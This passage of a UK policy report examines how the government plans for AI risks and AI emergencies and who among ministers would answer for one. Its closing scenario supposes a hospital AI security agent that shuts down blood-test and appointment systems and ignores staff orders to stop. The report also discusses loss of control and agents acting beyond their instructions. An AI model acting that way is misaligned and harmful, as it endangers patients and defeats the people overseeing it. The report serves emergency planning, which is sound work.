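The government published its fullest treatment of AI as a resilience problem, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the same day. It was the UK's first public assessment of long-term risks and was drawn from a classified version. It identifies 26 risks, from terrorism to plant pests, but has entries for only 25 because the government was still reviewing what to say about end-to-end encryption.

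The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it together. They first gathered evidence on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge that evidence. They then considered how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where there were none. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another.

The government did not score the risks for likelihood and impact, as it does in the register. A slow change spread across many parts of society is harder to express as a probability than a flood, which has a date and a cost. That is a fair reason, but without scores a reader cannot tell whether the government thinks AI is more serious than, say, animal disease. The government also warned that the mitigations in each entry were examples and might not represent current policy.

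The guidance suggests that organisations complete the analysis themselves by picking several chronic risks, writing short scenarios in which they combine, tracing how one could develop over up to 20 years and deciding what to do about it. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and companies try to hire more people to defend themselves but cannot find enough with the right skills.

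### What the government wrote about AI

The AI entry is four pages long and focuses on frontier AI. It begins with the economic and social benefits, then lists the lasting challenges as "outpacing safety measures, misuse, and potential disruptions to society and the economy".

Most of the entry concerns misuse and disruption. The government warned that AI could help criminals commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, and could make disinformation more convincing. Attackers could also corrupt the data a model learns from. Biased data could lead to unfair decisions about already vulnerable people. Businesses might use AI more to assist their staff than to replace them, but if fewer people had jobs, income tax receipts would fall. The entry also covers privacy, copyright, energy use and the concentration of power in a few large companies.

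In the short term, the government expected easier access to AI, especially open-source models, to help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, it was unsure how many jobs AI would destroy or create. It also thought an arms race "may ensue", which would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. The footnote on the arms race cites the press release for McFadden's NATO speech, in which he spoke as if the race had already begun.

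A diagram connects AI to seven other risks, two of which are acute. One is a cyber-attack. The other is an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is linked to AI because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". These two links have some practical value, since departments do have plans for acute risks.

The entry gives the AI Security Institute, McFadden's laboratory and the NHS AI Lab, which brings together health bodies, academics and technology companies, as examples of mitigation. It does not name a department responsible for the risk as a whole, although the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for one in 2023.

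The entry does not describe loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. The phrase "outpacing safety measures" comes closest, but the government did not explain what might happen if safety measures fell behind. It went on to describe harms from people misusing AI systems, from biased results, and from economic disruption as AI spreads.

The government's description of the technology was also out of date. In July 2025, it gave writing content, passing exams and making images from text as examples of what AI could do, and most of the sources it cited for AI's progress were from 2023 or earlier. Someone planning for the next 20 years would have needed to know about systems that could carry out long tasks on their own.

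McFadden's foreword mentions AI once, in a list of opportunities. He thought Britain could benefit from "growing our reputation for the safe and responsible use of AI".

### Did he narrow the problem or take it more seriously?

McFadden arguably took AI more seriously than his speeches suggest. He funded a laboratory, released intelligence so that businesses could act on it, and published an analysis that his predecessor had only promised. Hostile states were already experimenting with AI, while loss of control was still a forecast, so a minister with a limited budget could defend starting with existing attackers. The AI Security Institute was studying advanced models in another department, and McFadden had no need to duplicate its work.

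But McFadden gets too much credit in this case if Dowden's record is treated as only talk. The previous government had set up a team to examine AI models themselves, and that team became the AI Security Institute. McFadden's money went to the narrower purpose of strengthening cyber security, which Dowden had not neglected.

The evidence that he narrowed the problem is stronger. Of the three dangers Dowden had named in New York, McFadden spoke at length about misuse and hardly at all about accidents or misalignment. The same is true of the published analysis, apart from its material on bias and jobs. Secrecy does not explain the gap, since Dowden had discussed loss of control in a speech to the United Nations. A wish to avoid alarming people does not explain it either, since the government published a line about bioweapons.

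The new risk boards, operational plans and expert panels were for the most serious acute risks. The government expected to handle chronic risks mainly through policy changes rather than emergency planning. By classing AI as chronic and leaving loss of control out of the entry, the government gave nobody a public reason to plan for such an emergency.

McFadden told MPs in January 2025, "Past planning exercises have sometimes planned for the wrong thing." Hallett had found the same problem in the years before Covid. McFadden could have asked for one scenario in which a British company's AI system caused serious harm by accident and the company could not stop it. This would have taken few resources, and he had already seen from the CrowdStrike outage how quickly a fault at one trusted company could spread. When he left the post in September 2025, the government had published no such scenario.

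## Who would answer for an AI emergency now?

When McFadden moved to the Department for Work and Pensions in September 2025, Darren Jones replaced him as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. A day later Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister at the Home Office, also became a Cabinet Office minister. Jones presumably inherited overall responsibility for resilience, since Oppong-Asare had said it belonged to the Chancellor of the Duchy. Jarvis had the day-to-day brief, which the Cabinet Office combined with cyber security, and he gave speeches and answered MPs' questions on both.

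### Jarvis on AI

Jarvis did not mention AI in his October 2025 speech at a conference in Canary Wharf, *Everyone has a role to play in building our national resilience*. He gave climate change as his example of a chronic risk. He also described chairing the ministerial COBR meeting in Exercise Pegasus, a simulated pandemic with thousands of participants.

Jarvis said more about loss of control in his February 2026 answer to Iqbal Mohamed. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included the loss-of-control scenarios missing from the public documents, according to UK Parliament. He did not describe the scenarios or say who would respond if one occurred. That month, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the science department, answered an MP's question to the department about the risks of advanced AI, UK Parliament records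 show. His department was responsible for the risk, but a different department ran the emergency system.

Jarvis gave his main speech on AI at CyberUK in Glasgow on 22 April 2026, concluding that "we cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The National Cyber Security Centre had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, over twice as many as the year before. Anthropic had just revealed its Claude Mythos model, which in testing had found, without human help, thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, including some that experts had missed for over two decades.

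He announced £90 million for cyber resilience and a pledge for large companies to sign. His bigger idea was a national defence system in which AI would find and repair weaknesses in critical networks by itself, faster than any human could. He asked the leading AI companies to help the government build it.

There is a good case for this, since attackers will have similar tools. But the plan would let AI systems change the networks that hospitals and power stations depend on. Jarvis did not discuss what would happen if one of these systems made a mistake, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

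Jarvis became Defence Secretary on 11 June 2026, and Angela Eagle took over his brief for about five weeks. The progress report on McFadden's action plan came out during that time, on 14 July, with a foreword by the Security Minister. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) covers AI mainly in one paragraph about "large, overlapping risks to the UK's economy, jobs, and social trust", with deepfakes and cyber-attacks on supply chains as examples. The government also said frontier AI had made attacks faster and larger, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026).

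The National Risk Register published the same day has seven new risks. They include cyber-attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, and interference in the democratic process (Defence Online, 2026). None of the additions described in the progress report concerns an AI system acting on its own. But officials were reviewing the method behind the classified assessment so that it could consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. That could make it easier to plan for a cyber emergency with no human attacker.

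### Burnham's reorganisation

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, made Louise Haigh both Chancellor and First Secretary of State. Jones left the government, while McFadden stayed at Work and Pensions, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*Ministerial Appointments*, 2026).

Burnham also abolished the science department. Its work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. The Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. The UK Government fact sheet on the changes does not mention cyber security, but Computer Weekly reported that it also went to DCMS, citing an internal document that the science department confirmed.

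In June 2025, Starmer moved responsibility for government and public-sector cyber security from the Cabinet Office to the science department (Starmer 2025, *Machinery of Government*). For the next 13 months, that department handled both AI and public-sector cyber security, while the Cabinet Office handled resilience. Burnham then brought AI and resilience together but left cyber security elsewhere.

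Burnham created the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses No. 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, and put a new AI Taskforce inside it. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan, now Minister for AI, leads it and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and is based with Haigh. With so many senior people involved, the government could easily lose time in an emergency working out which of them was in charge.

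The Taskforce may not have been meant for emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes a remit to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". The Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had a clear goal and a direct line to the Prime Minister.

### Who has the resilience brief?

The official role pages do not show who would answer for an AI emergency. Haigh's duties include "oversight of all Cabinet Office policy", according to the UK Government, which must cover resilience because the COBR Directorate is in the Cabinet Office. Jarvis returned as Security Minister on 21 July, but his Cabinet Office brief no longer includes resilience and civil contingencies. The *Minister of State (Security Minister)* page lists only national security policy coordination under that brief, and the page for the post that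 used to include the other two areas shows only former holders.

Three junior Cabinet Office ministers are possible alternatives. The *Mark Ferguson MP* page lists procurement, property and civil service reform among his duties. The *Parliamentary Secretary* pages for Baroness Twycross, who is also a DCMS minister, and Sally Jameson, who is also a housing minister, list no duties.

Haigh probably answers for resilience overall, as earlier Chancellors did, and Jarvis or a junior minister probably does some of the daily work. This division of work may be clear inside the Cabinet Office, but anyone outside it has to guess. The public could find out more under Dowden. A *Parliamentary Secretary* page from that period, for a post Alex Burghart held until 2024, lists "Resilience, including AI" among the subjects on which the minister supported Dowden.

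### The measures of October 2026

Narayan made the government's most detailed statement on AI emergencies on 12 October 2026. He told MPs that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which they "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Dowden had raised this danger in New York three years earlier, and Narayan now set out measures to address it.

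The most developed measure dealt with ordinary software flaws. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reported that two pilot programmes involving 18 departments had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, where organisations store their software. These results are hard to judge without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many the AI missed. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme, starting with help for the highest-risk systems.

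Planning for incidents caused by AI agents was at a much earlier stage. Narayan said the government was "taking the first steps" and was developing its plans with the National Cyber Security Centre, DCMS and the AI Security Institute. He did not mention the COBR Directorate, the team that would have to run the plan. It may well have been involved, since the statement came from the Cabinet Office.

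The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) justifies having a separate plan by saying that an incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the major incidents governments are designed to handle. A minister who waits for a morning briefing might respond several hours too late.

The third measure concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The Bill aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said the government was considering how the rules could deal with loss of control. For example, operators might have to report near misses, such as an agent that someone stopped just in time, so that others could learn from them. He had not yet proposed a clause. He promised to consult parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators, and to keep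 Parliament informed as the Bill progressed.

Narayan was firmer in a speech at Imperial College London the same day. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate of four. He presented the AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical specialists, as the modern equivalent. The comparison is slightly generous, because factory inspectors could enforce the law, whereas Narayan had spent recent weeks negotiating with AI companies and the US government to keep the Institute's pre-release access to new models. He told the companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he announced no power to stop them.

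Jarvis had promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer of 2026, but in October Narayan was still calling it "upcoming". In December the Institute for Government published a comment piece, *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, on what Burnham's government could do about the risks.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose several hospitals use the same company's AI agent to find and repair security flaws. One night, though nobody has attacked the hospitals, the agent starts shutting down the systems that handle blood tests and appointments, apparently because it has classed them as unsafe. Staff tell it to stop, but it carries on.

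The harm could be severe. A criminal cyber attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

The table shows who would probably act. "Published" means an official or press source gives the role or its location, and "inferred" means it follows from someone's general duties.

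| Step | Before July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Keep patients safe and lead the response | Health Secretary and health department (inferred from the lead department model) | The same (inferred) |
| Contain the damage to the network | National Cyber Security Centre, with the hospitals and the supplier (inferred) | The same (inferred) |
| Set public-sector cyber policy | Science Secretary and science department (published) | DCMS (published); Liz Lloyd as Cyber Minister (title published, role in a crisis inferred) |
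| Find out why the agent ignored instructions | AI Security Institute, in the science department (location published, role inferred) | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office (role in planning published, role on the night inferred) |
| Press the AI company to withdraw the agent | Science Secretary or Narayan (inferred) | Narayan, in the Cabinet Office (inferred) |
| Coordinate departments if the disruption spreads | COBR Directorate (published), under Jones or Jarvis (inferred) | COBR Directorate (published), under Haigh (inferred) |

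The first two steps would hardly change. Doctors would cancel operations and use paper records, and technicians would try to disconnect the agent. At first, everyone might reasonably think this was a cyber-attack and call the National Cyber Security Centre. Only someone who understood the agent would realise that there was no attacker and that copies in other hospitals might do the same thing.

The new arrangement should help because the AI Security Institute and the COBR Directorate now belong to the same department. Haigh could bring their staff together without asking another Secretary of State, whereas before July Jones would have had to go through the science department. That might have taken only one phone call, so the benefit is probably greater in the months before an emergency, when officials have to write and rehearse plans together.

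Withdrawing the agent is harder. A responsible company would switch it off as soon as it understood the problem, and the government would need no special powers. But the company might dispute the cause or fear that a sudden shutdown would break other customers' systems. According to McFadden's action plan, ministers had few legal means to step in quickly without a company's consent.

The Bill may fill part of this gap. An MP told the Commons that it would give the Science Secretary "sweeping new powers to direct critical entities" (Westminster Brief, 2026). That post no longer exists, so the powers would presumably pass to the minister in charge of DCMS, but the officials who best understood the agent worked for Narayan and Haigh. The term "critical entity" also fits a hospital or its supplier more easily than the company that trained the underlying model.

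If the agent then began to disrupt a water company too, two lead departments would need help and the case for convening COBR would be strong. Burnham might chair it himself. Lloyd, Narayan, Jarvis, Haigh and the Health Secretary would all have some claim to speak for the government. Even Lloyd's department is unclear, because LabourList's *Latest ministerial appointments* (2026) listed her in the business department in July, although cyber policy had gone to DCMS.

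### Does the new structure help?

In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government called the changes to strengthen the centre of government "vital, long overdue", but worried that they did not go far enough. In the Lords, a minister defended "the elevation of AI", as Computer Weekly quoted it, arguing that AI now affects every area of policy.

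The argument is stronger for emergencies. In 2023, Dowden could warn about loss of control and leave the details to another department. Haigh has the AI Security Institute, the AI minister and the crisis team in or around her department, so she cannot easily blame a colleague if nobody writes a plan.

Heloise Dunlop, also of the Institute for Government, thought the break-up of the science department was "a mistake". In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she argued that the department had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Narayan now works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, neither of which has the Government Digital Service. Dunlop thought three departments with broader briefs would find it harder to coordinate than one. She added that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions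 of pounds, including lost productivity, and that the science department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up.

Dunlop was writing mainly about technology policy and getting the public sector to use AI, so her argument does not settle who would best manage an emergency, but it does apply to cyber security. Most of the AI dangers that ministers have described since 2023 are cyber-attacks, and an agent that goes wrong will usually do damage through computer networks. Splitting AI and cyber policy between departments makes it more likely that one team will study the agent while another studies the network. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* complained more broadly about fragmentation. It also reported that Narayan's place at Cabinet was a chair at the edge of the room, although he told his audience at Imperial that Burnham had given him "a seat at the cabinet table".

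The departments involved have some links. Twycross is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and DCMS, and DCMS is helping to plan for incidents caused by AI agents. The fact sheet announces no move for the National Cyber Security Centre, whose staff would do much of the urgent work. The new structure is probably better for handling loss of control, where the government had done least, and somewhat worse for AI-assisted hacking, where it already had experienced people. The advantage depends on the COBR Directorate taking a full part in Narayan's planning.

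The MP in the Commons debate wanted to go further and have ministers look at Denmark, which created a ministry for resilience in August 2024 under a single Cabinet minister. He accepted that it was too early to know whether the Danish model worked better. He objected that the British model spread responsibility so thinly that "no single Minister owns the problem".

Dunlop more modestly advised Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities, since the reorganisation had already happened. In May 2026 Thomas-Symonds had told an MP that an updated list of ministers' duties was still in production (*List of Ministerial Responsibilities*, 2026). On 22 October, ten days after Narayan's statement, officials updated the Cabinet Office's *Government ministers and responsibilities* page with new contact details for the health department. According to the page, the list itself dates from October 2024, when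 McFadden was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster.
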